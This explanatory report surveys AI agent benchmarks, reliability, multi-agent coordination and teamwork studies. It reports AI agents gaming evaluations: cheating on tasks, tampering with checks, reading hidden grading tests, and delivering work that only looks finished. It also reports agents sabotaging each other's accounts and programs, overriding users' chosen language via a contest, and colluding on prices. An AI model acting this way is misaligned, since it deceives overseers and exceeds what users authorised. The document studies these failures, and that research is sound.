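Agents' Last Exam consists of 122 multi-step professional assignments and awards partial credit. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3 percent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the November version scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost, and 5.5 points above Fable 5.2. The comparison with Fable is slightly uneven. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that Fable's score covers only 113 of the tasks because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model was used.

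A company that runs the same job every month also needs the agent to succeed every time. AA-AnalystAgent, a test from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, measures how well models find and combine figures in real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five of its attempts. A model with a 91 percent chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would score about the same, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. A model can therefore do very well on a single attempt and still be unreliable for a monthly report.

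Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) uses a stricter standard, because its main score counts only whole projects that a client would accept. It contains 240 projects that freelancers supplied from their work on Upwork, including architectural plans, animations, data analysis and web applications. The projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less, and the average price was about $633. Scale uses 230 for scoring and has published the other ten. Human evaluators judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

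When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Fable 5 in July 2026, ahead of 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. By October the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded about a fifth of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Part of the rise comes from better harnesses. In the July tests, each agent had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. Because agents tended to be too optimistic about their own output, the Center for AI Safety added a separate critic agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

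The Center for AI Safety also found that agents' success rates on the index were flat or rose slightly with the time a project took people. If every project were a series of similar steps, agents would fail more often on the longer ones. Agents finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. The formula can still describe a particular job, but the hours a person would need are a poor guide to how many steps an agent will take or how hard those steps will be for it.

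### What the tests leave out

Each project in the Remote Labor Index comes with a brief and all the necessary files. Scale excluded work that requires direct contact with the client or evaluation over a long period. These choices make grading fair and repeatable, but they also remove some common difficulties of office work.

Requests are often unclear. The clinic's manager might ask for "the usual gloves" when the clinic has bought two kinds, and the agent would have to guess, look through old orders or ask. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the result. A test in which nobody can reply won't measure how well it decides when to ask.

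An agent may also lack access to something it needs. Ritchie and colleagues gave every model a full description of the available tools at the start, but an agent in an office may discover halfway through a task that the employee it works for cannot open the contract store. It then has to find out who can grant access and wait, without looking for a way around the restriction. Sometimes the information isn't in any system. If only a colleague in purchasing knows that the supplier agreed to a discount by telephone, the agent has to know whom to ask. Some tests do include another party, such as τ²-bench, which Ritchie and colleagues mention and in which both the agent and a user can operate tools. However, a single user who is part of the test is much simpler to deal with than a department.

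Xu and colleagues use "openness" to mean how much of the relevant information, objects and rules an agent must discover during the work rather than being given them beforehand. By this definition, a project with a full brief and a complete folder of files is fairly closed. An agent that does well on such a project may do worse when it has to work out the rules as it goes.

Some consequences also appear only after the test ends. The clinic may notice in three weeks that the gloves are the wrong size, or find out at the end of the year that its agent recorded purchases under the wrong supplier. A grader who checked the accounting system just after the order went out could mark both jobs as complete.

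Most of these omissions make the tests easier than office work, but some make agents look less useful than they are. At work, a manager can choose jobs that the agent handles well, answer its questions midway or correct a draft that is almost right. A freelance project with one unacceptable fault doesn't count toward the automation rate, though it might still save a professional a day's work. An agent that scores 20 percent on the Remote Labor Index may therefore still help with some of the other 80 percent of projects, but the score doesn't show that a company could hand over a fifth of its work without checking it.

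### Work that only looks finished

One project in the Remote Labor Index asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the image might have accepted the work, but anyone who later tried to use the model would have found the problem.

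Reward hacking is when a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. A model rewarded during training for passing a check may learn to pass it this way. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) built tests around shortcuts that could arise in ordinary work with tools. An agent can skip a verification step, infer the answer from information near the task, or tamper with the evaluation function. Some tasks are chained together, so researchers can vary the length of the job.

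Cheating by an agent is harder to catch than an ordinary mistake because the result resembles success. The Center for AI Safety had this problem with the automated judge it built for the Remote Labor Index, an agent that opened the finished files and decided whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted the judge to match human ratings of earlier models and then tried it on newer ones. It accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 and 8.33 percent. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help to track progress, but a company that relied on it to approve work would have accepted many poor deliverables. To catch the bathroom image, a judge has to open the 3D project and inspect it, and agents still lack the skill to operate such software.

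Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup, released its Frontier Hazard Tracker in early December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker's cheating test covers 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It has developed other safety tests with Nvidia, but there is no obvious sign of favouritism, since Nvidia's open model was among those that cheated most often.

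Even the low cheating rates matter for agents that work all day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet many opportunities to cheat in a day's ordinary work. If an agent had 20 such opportunities a day and an independent 0.8 percent chance of cheating on each, it would cheat at least once on about 15 percent of days. At 4.1 percent, it would do so on about 57 percent of days. These figures are rough because an agent may be more or less likely to cheat in a real job than in Gray Swan's scenarios.

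Cheating rates depend on the scenarios tested. On CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety designed, Opus 5.5 cheated 11 percent of the time, nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's test. It was still the most honest model in the October results that IT Brew reported. Muse Spark 1.3 was next at 39 percent, and a Grok model came last at 78 percent. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an explicit instruction such as "Do your own work" can reduce cheating because current models follow instructions very closely. But users have to think of a shortcut to forbid it, and Mazeika expects more capable models to find new ones.

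### When several agents need the same person

People can catch errors that automated checks miss, but their time is limited. If a manager spends three minutes checking each step of a 20-step job, supervising it takes an hour, and eight such jobs would fill the working day. Companies can cap the number of steps, save human checks for risky actions, and try to make better use of people's attention. Splitting the work among more agents introduces new failures at the handovers.

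*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) examines what should happen when several agents have questions for one person. In one example, two coding agents have stopped work and are waiting for the same developer. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

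In the model, each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period, it can search existing records or do work that doesn't depend on that information. It can also submit a question to the person, continue while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Delays, searches, interruptions and answers all carry a penalty, and the aim is to keep the expected total as low as possible.

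A failed search is itself informative, because it makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer. Let r be the initial chance that the answer is in the records and s the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

rs(1 − s)ᵏ / (1 − r + r(1 − s)ᵏ)

With r at 80 percent and s at 50 percent, the first search has a 40 percent chance of success. That chance falls to 33 percent after one failure, 25 percent after two and 17 percent after three. At some point another search will probably take more effort than it saves, and the agent should ask instead.

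One result is that an agent with plenty of other work can be better off asking a question early instead of only as a last resort, because the person can answer while it continues. GPT-6 Astra can already work this way in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It asks a question, goes on with whatever doesn't depend on the reply, and waits before consequential decisions. But if every agent asks early, the questions pile up for the same person.

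Wang and colleagues also prove that no rule can always find the best order if it ranks each question using only the situation of the agent that asked it. Suppose the clinic's manager answers one question an hour. The agent buying gloves can do nothing more until it gets an answer, and each hour of delay costs 2 euros. An agent buying a dental chair loses 5 euros for each hour its job runs late, but it still has two hours of other work to do. The manager should answer the glove question first, because the chair agent loses nothing by waiting until the second hour.

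If another agent is buying an X-ray machine, and has two hours of other work and a delay cost of 10 euros an hour, the manager should use the first two hours for the chair and the X-ray machine and leave the gloves until last, which costs 4 euros in delay. Answering the glove question first would push one of the others into the third hour, at a cost of at least 5 euros. The glove question therefore moves from first place to last, even though the glove purchase itself is unchanged.

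An exact solution quickly becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a method that solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair, and uses the difference to estimate how much two tasks delay each other by sharing a person. They tested it on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. On average, its cost was within 0.07 percent of the best possible and 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask the person. In a smaller trial, AI agents in Codex completed every procurement task correctly, and the new method had the lowest average cost in every setting tested.

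The savings depend on generous assumptions. They require that the person's answers and the agents' search results are always correct, and that the system has or can estimate the probability that each search will succeed. They also require a central controller that tracks every agent's progress and selects which question the person answers next. An employee who uses one company's agent for email and another's for accounts has no such controller, and each agent will interrupt without information about what the other needs.

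## When several AI agents work on one task

The agents buying the clinic's gloves, dental chair and X-ray machine shared only the manager's time. Agents working on one task depend on each other much more. One may need another's result before it can start, two may try to change the same file, and their work has to fit together at the end. A larger team can do more at once but has more work to combine.

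### Coordination as managing dependencies

Malone and Crowston's *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994) defines coordination as managing the dependencies between activities. If two activities don't depend on each other, there is nothing to coordinate. Malone and Crowston meant the definition to cover people, computers and even insect colonies, and to apply to rivals as well as partners.

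Suppose the clinic's manager asks a team of agents to check whether any of 40 suppliers has charged more than its contract allows. The job would involve four of the dependencies that Malone and Crowston list.

| Dependency | In the supplier review | Ways to manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | Two agents want to edit the same spreadsheet | First come, first served; an order of priority; a manager's decision |
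| Prerequisite | The total has to wait for the last supplier's figures | Notification, sequencing, tracking |
| Usability | One agent lists prices with tax and another without | A common standard; asking whoever will use the result |
| Task and subtask | Someone has to turn 40 suppliers into separate assignments | Choosing goals and splitting up the work |

### Three ways to arrange a team

In an orchestrator-worker setup, one agent, the orchestrator, reads the manager's request and splits the suppliers into four batches of ten. It sends each batch to a worker, with instructions on which invoices to check and how to report the result. The workers look up the contracts and reply only to the orchestrator, which looks for gaps, sends back anything that seems wrong and writes the report. Because the orchestrator sees all the results, it may notice that two workers treated tax differently. But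 a mistake in its instructions reaches every worker, and the workers may have to wait for the orchestrator.

When agents work as peers with a shared board, none of them is in charge. Each agent reads the request, then posts on the board which suppliers it will check and what it finds. If one discovers that the accounts list several suppliers under a parent company, it can post that so the others don't have to look for it. The agents also have to agree on who writes the report, because it won't get written if each leaves it to the others.

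Parallel copies of an agent exchange no messages or files, so they can neither help nor mislead each other. The manager could give ten copies four suppliers each and have an ordinary program combine the answers into one list. Or every copy could check all 40 suppliers, and the program would keep the answer that most copies gave. Parallel copies are not a multi-agent system in the strict sense, but they are a useful comparison because if a team that communicates does no better, the money spent on its messages was wasted.

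### What extra agents can speed up

Suppose one agent would need ten hours for the supplier review. Three of those hours go on work that has to happen in sequence, such as deciding at the start what counts as an overcharge and writing the report at the end. The other seven go on checking suppliers, which ten agents could do side by side in 42 minutes. The job then takes 3.7 hours, so the team is 2.7 times as fast as one agent. In general, if a share s of the work must happen in sequence, n agents can speed up the job by at most:

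1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. It doesn't account for communication between agents. If every agent may have to communicate with every other, a team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a number that grows roughly with the square of the team's size.

| Agents | Greatest speed-up if 30% is sequential | Greatest speed-up if 5% is sequential | Pairs of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
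| 5 | 2.3 times | 4.2 times | 10 |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 6.9 times | 45 |
| 45 | 3.2 times | 14 times | 990 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 times | 20 times | 49,995,000 |

An orchestrator avoids most of these links because each worker communicates only with the orchestrator. A shared board also gives each agent a single link, but the agents still have to read each other's posts. If 45 agents each post one finding and read all the others, that makes 1,980 reads in total.

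Real teams of AI agents don't use every possible link between members. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, logged the messages and file use in 1,902 runs of programming tasks by up to 16 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The number of messages at first grew almost as fast as the square of the team's size. Much of that growth came from introductions early in each run. In the largest teams, the growth levelled off as agents began addressing everyone at once.

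The pattern of messages also depended on the task. In one experiment, the researchers split a program's specification into four parts and divided them among the agents, who had to piece it back together. The agents formed a dense network of messages. In another, each agent handled one or more consecutive steps of a processing chain and had to agree only on how neighbouring steps connected. With 16 agents on this task, hardly any agent messaged another by name. Requiring eight-agent teams to use shared files cut the text the models produced by about 42 percent on the message-heavy task, but it raised the cost on the chain, where agents already coordinated mostly through files.

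Some of the eight-agent teams had only four parts of a specification to divide among their agents, so four agents had none. Those four sent 62 percent of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

Destefanis and Aste also tried naming one agent as coordinator in its prompt. The other agents did not start routing their messages through it, and the teams did not reliably succeed more often. A real orchestrator has much more control than an agent that is only called coordinator. Agents in these runs could reach the hidden tests used to grade them, and some read the tests, so the researchers repeated the main conditions in 244 runs with the tests out of reach. The agents still looked for the tests in four fifths of those runs, and the results on coordinators and shared files still held.

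### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a much larger team of peers. The company gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could post to a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was real and new. Running Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws. Separate agents running the same model, each assigned a different section of code and unable to communicate, found 21.

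These totals are not directly comparable. The team used 27 million tokens, or roughly 100,000 per flaw, while the separate agents used 6.5 million, or roughly 310,000 per flaw. The separate agents were also told to stay within each project's core code, while the team could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the core. Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw when it counted only flaws in the core code. The company would have had to run 45 agents without the forum, with the same freedom and budget, to measure what the forum contributed.

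Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the team missed nine that the separate agents found. Using both methods would therefore find the most flaws. The team's agents divided some of the work without anyone planning it, building their own tools and coming to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects such specialisation to beat uncoordinated searching in future. A team running the company's Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, which suggests that the choice of model also mattered a great deal.

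Searching for flaws needs little coordination in Malone and Crowston's sense. If one agent overlooks a flaw, no other agent's work suffers.

### Teams against one agent with the same budget

A team calls a model many more times than a single agent does, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computing. The same money could pay for asking one model the question several times and taking the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies for this effect. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single answer from one model, but in 53 of these it no longer led when compared with a vote among repeated answers. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points below alternatives that used repeated answers or a similar budget.

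In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, five agents were more accurate when their separate answers were put to a simple vote than when they went on to debate the question. Single answers were right 67.0 percent of the time. The vote, taken before any debate, was right 74.7 percent of the time, and the debates were right 71.5 percent of the time.

Debate is also expensive, because each agent has to read what the others wrote. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads only the others' latest answers, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the tokens would pay for this many separate answers:

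KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call, and the prompt makes up the rest. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompts, the total is as many tokens as 20 single calls would use.

A simplified model in the same paper helps explain how discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a 30 percent chance of switching to the right answer, and a right agent has a 10 percent chance of switching to a wrong one. If 60 percent of the agents start out right, the share rises to 66 percent after one round. If 80 percent start out right, it falls to 78 percent, because more agents can switch to a wrong answer and fewer can switch to the right one. With these chances, the share moves toward 75 percent wherever it starts. The model doesn't account for the fact that real agents are presumably harder to talk out of a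 right answer when most of their peers agree with them, but it suggests why discussion might help weak AI models more than strong ones.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found signs of the same thing in tasks that require agents to use tools. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, keeping the tools and the limit on total steps the same. On average, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents, but results varied widely between tasks.

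On a financial analysis test, an orchestrator with workers scored 63.1 percent, compared with 34.9 percent for a single agent. One worker could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. On a planning test in the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8 percent of the time, compared with 28.2 percent for orchestrated teams and 17.0 percent for parallel copies. Making a stone wall takes three moves in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. The orchestrated team had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and spent much of its budget on messages about it.

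The test closest to the clinic's work covers common business activities and gives agents 16 tools. Using a team made little difference to the score. Agents that debated as peers scored 66.4 percent, compared with 62.9 percent for a single agent and 62.1 percent for an orchestrated team.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce accuracy once a single agent could do a task more than about 45 percent of the time. Their statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 percent of the combinations held back for testing, although it explained only about 37 percent of the variation in scores. They published a later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). The strongest models used to estimate the 45 percent figure were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all now more than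 a year old. Newer models pass that mark on more tasks, which would leave fewer tasks where a team helps. But they may also coordinate better, and it's hard to tell from data on older models which effect is larger.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens. The single agents did as well or better on questions that take several steps of reasoning. The researchers' explanation, drawn from information theory, is that passing a finding from one agent to the next can lose information about the answer but can't add any. This argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of all the text it is given, but real models overlook things in long or messy texts. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reported that structured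 teams did better when the researchers badly corrupted the input on purpose.

The argument also assumes that one agent could have all the material. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when every agent has the same evidence, messages between them cannot add information, though they may still help a model reason about that evidence. If the evidence is split among the agents, a team can in principle do something that no member could do alone.

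### When agents build on each other's work

In *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents had to add one feature each to the same software. With every model tested, the pair succeeded less often than a single agent assigned both features. Success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. *CoCoBench* (2026), which uses simulated physical tasks and includes newer models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, found a smaller decline, from an average success rate of 48.8 percent with two agents to 43.1 percent with four.

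Destefanis and Aste traced one such failure to a disagreement about rounding. They split an eight-step calculation among eight agents, one step each, and the team failed in all ten runs. In every run, the agents discussed whether to round the figures at each step or only at the end, but never settled it. The rule affected how one agent's step fed into another's, and neither agent was responsible for setting it. This is the usability dependency from the supplier review, where one agent's prices include tax and another's don't. A manager who anticipated the problem could prevent it with one sentence in the instructions.

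In a much looser project, Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. All the games were bad. They did not run at human speed, and their interfaces made little sense. Anthropic told some teams to form particular groups, such as programmers and play testers, and gave others one agent as chief executive, but neither arrangement made much difference.

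Although the games did not improve, the agents' teamwork changed a lot between generations of models. Programmers working on shared code submit changes as pull requests, which take effect only when someone merges them. A team of 80 agents running Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests and left most of them unmerged, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but largely by keeping to their own files. That is a sensible way to manage a shared resource, but it doesn't ensure that the parts match. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, merged most of their changes while also working a good deal on each other's files.

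Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their working copy of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Eighty copies of a model therefore make less varied choices than 80 people would, and if one makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too.

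### Information that only one agent has

Teams should be useful when evidence is scattered, provided the members share what they know and believe each other. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, but groups running the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

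Human groups often fail in the same way, but they are better at following an acknowledged expert. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford, Emory and Apple, tested teams of AI agents on several exercises that psychologists use with human teams. In one, the team imagines a fire on a yacht and ranks 15 items by how useful they would be for survival. The researchers gave one of four agents the reasoning behind the US Coast Guard's ranking. After four rounds of discussion, the teams' rankings contained 56 percent more error than the expert agent's own. When the researchers told the team which agent was the expert, the figure was 59 percent. In earlier research, human teams matched their best member once they knew who it was.

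In the transcripts, the agents often compromised. In a similar exercise about a crash on the moon, the expert agent argued against moving a portable heater up the list, partly because spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent praised the argument and proposed eighth place as a compromise. In two of the three exercises, teams whose members compromised more did significantly worse, and in all three, larger teams fell further short of their expert. Compromising also gave teams some protection when the researchers told one agent to sabotage the ranking, because the others diluted its bad advice as well.

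These exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models that are now old. Pappu and colleagues also gave five sets of academic and factual questions to teams that included stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They report that these teams fell 6.3 to 41.1 percent short of their experts. That is a hard standard, because the expert on each question is any member who answered it correctly, if there was one.

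A comparison with the best single model is more useful to someone deciding whether to use a team. Teams that did not know which member was strongest on each question scored below the best single model on all five sets, though on four of them the gap was two points or less, which could be chance with 100 questions per set. When the researchers named the strongest member for each question, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five sets. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, they scored 36 percent against 29 percent. So the stronger models made some use of expertise when someone pointed it out. Outside an experiment, though, people usually can't tell in advance which model will be best on each question.

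Agents must also be able to reject what others tell them. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent relied on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped enough for it to catch the contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, agents running Mythos 5 still made about 85 percent of routing decisions correctly, while accuracy for Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. Training agents to trust each other more would help with the hidden facts but make them more likely to believe lies.

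### Agents with incompatible instructions

Malone and Crowston observed that a programmer usually has complete control over a computer program's incentives, whereas people have their own motives. AI agents are less predictable than the programs of 1994, partly because different people can give them conflicting instructions.

Anthropic designed an experiment based on a situation it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, at first without knowing about the other two. With every model tested, the agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and turned to sabotage. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet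 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents reached a truce by holding a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The losing agents then gave up the language their users had asked for. The agents managed the dependency well, but those users never agreed to the contest.

Agents that are meant to compete can also coordinate too readily. Anthropic ran a simulated market in which three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each aiming to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Infobae reported a 2026 incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face in which agents that were meant to be isolated organised themselves without being asked.

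### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The largest success for a team of agents so far came in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who settled whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, describes how about 10,000 agents settled the question in 88 hours. They proved that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

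The effort combined all three arrangements. OpenAI divided its agents into groups and let them communicate only within their own group. At first, the groups worked like parallel copies, and the agents within each group worked like peers. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. Staff took on part of an orchestrator's job. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity after about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from other problems and gave them that result to build on. Later, staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and shared them with the others.

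The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on the problem and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. If each message went to a single agent, the messages could have connected at most about 5 percent of the possible pairs in a group of 10,000 agents. Most of the work must have happened within individual agents.

The task suited a team like this in several ways. The agents all had the same goal and could read the same stored copy of the internet, so no crucial fact was available to only one of them. They could try many approaches at once, and a failed attempt used up only computing time, whereas a failed purchase might leave the clinic with 400 boxes of gloves. People could also be confident in the result. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, once a proof is in Lean, mathematicians only have to confirm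 that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. But the Lean check came after the 88 hours, so it doesn't explain how the agents rejected faulty arguments during that time.

The agents also built their proof on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems, and the credit is in dispute. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, which few tasks would justify.

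OpenAI did not run 10,000 agents without messaging for comparison, so nobody knows how much the messages contributed. Some of the benefit of using many agents would remain without messages. If each agent had an independent 0.1 percent chance of finding the decisive idea, one agent would almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 would find it would be over 99.99 percent. Copies of one model produce ideas too similar for their chances to be independent, so it was important that OpenAI encouraged its groups to try different approaches.

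In the clinic's supplier review, errors add up across the 40 suppliers as they do across the steps of a long job. If the team had a 99 percent chance of getting each supplier right, it would get the whole report right only 67 percent of the time. The manager can easily confirm a reported overcharge by checking the contract and the invoice. But if an agent misses an overcharge, the manager sees the same result as for a supplier that charged the right price.

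## AI systems working among several people

The clinic's supplier review involved one manager who wanted a report, but most office work involves several people with their own jobs and priorities. Much of what they need from each other never appears in anyone's instructions, so an AI system can manage every dependency it has been told about and still miss things its coworkers need.

### What collaboration adds to coordination

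Two drivers at a traffic light coordinate perfectly well without caring whether the other gets home. Collaboration requires more than that, and the philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of the difference in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992). Bratman sets three conditions for people who do something together, such as painting a house:

- Mutual responsiveness: each tries to respond to what the other intends and does, and knows that the other is trying to do the same.
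- Commitment to the joint activity: each intends that they paint the house together, even if one wants a nicer house and the other wants the pay.
- Commitment to mutual support: each is prepared to help the other do their part.

People and programs can meet some conditions but not others. The shop's agent and the courier's agent respond closely to each other's offers over the broken lamp, but they aren't both committed to a joint activity. Bratman describes two singers who perform a duet although neither would help if the other lost the tune. They sing together on purpose, but they don't cooperate in the full sense. The help can be limited, since Bratman requires only that one person would help the other in some situations where help is needed.

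The computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus developed similar ideas into a formal theory, SharedPlans, in *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (1996). For a group to have a collaborative plan, its members must agree on at least an outline of how to do the task, and know that they agree. Each must intend that the group do the task and that the others succeed in their parts. For each part, one or more members must also have a plan.

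Grosz and Kraus distinguish intending to do something from intending that something happen. A clinic manager can intend to order a dental chair and also intend that an electrician wire it in on Monday. The manager won't do the wiring and doesn't need to know how it works, but the second intention is a reason to help the electrician and to avoid plans that would get in the way.

Both accounts require intentions, and it is disputed whether language models have any. If they have none, then on these accounts no AI system built on them could collaborate, whatever it did. One reply is to read the conditions as tests of behaviour. An evaluator can check whether an agent changes its work when a colleague's plans change, keeps to the group's goal under pressure, and helps when a colleague gets stuck. This reading is fairly close to Bratman's own view, because he explains intentions largely by what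 they do, such as settling a question, prompting a search for means and ruling out conflicting plans. It also fits the aim of Grosz and Kraus, who wanted their theory to help people design machines.

The behavioural reading also leaves out what colleagues owe each other. A colleague who breaks a commitment owes the others an explanation and may lose their trust, but passing a test doesn't put an agent under any such obligation.

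### An agent that never warns a colleague

Suppose the clinic's agent orders the dental chair, and a receptionist books the electrician for Monday. The supplier then emails that the chair won't arrive until Thursday. The agent enters the new date in the accounting system and marks its job complete, but doesn't tell the receptionist. The electrician comes on Monday, before the chair has arrived.

If collaboration depends on real intentions, whether the agent was collaborating depends on why it stayed silent, which the order record doesn't show. It may never have connected the supplier's email with the electrician's visit, a mistake that a busy human colleague fully committed to refitting the room could also make. But if it made the connection and did nothing because the electrician wasn't part of its job, it was doing its own task beside the receptionist rather than collaborating.

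On the behavioural reading, the agent failed to give support, and an evaluator can change the case to find out why. If the agent warns the receptionist once the electrician's booking appears in the same email thread, it probably didn't notice the problem in the original case. If it still says nothing, it probably lacks a tendency to help. The evaluator can run this test without first settling whether models have intentions.

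The clinic could have prevented this mistake through good coordination, such as a rule that sends every change of delivery date to the receptionist. A commitment to mutual support matters most when nobody has written such a rule.

### How models treat a difficult teammate

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on 18 models in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. Their Stanford-led benchmark has 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork. Each model first does a task alone with all the facts, then in a team where nothing goes wrong, and then in a team where one member creates a problem. Only tasks that a model can solve alone count toward its score, so a low score indicates poor teamwork rather than a lack of ability. The teams include no people. The difficult teammate follows a script that branches according to the model's replies, and the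 other teammates are language models.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with extra reasoning, had the highest overall score, 82.2 out of 100. At default settings, Argon scored 76.6, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 76.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.0.

One task closely resembles the late chair example. The model places orders for a university purchasing team, and a supplier announces that prices will rise 9 percent on Monday. A colleague on leave has an approved order for £18,640 due to go out on Monday. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue, found the order and placed it early, which saved £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the same notice four times but protected only its own orders and never opened the queue. The results were reversed in a task about a surgery schedule. Opus checked a colleague's list and had a patient with a latex allergy moved to the first slot, as the unit's rules required,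 while Astra never opened the list.

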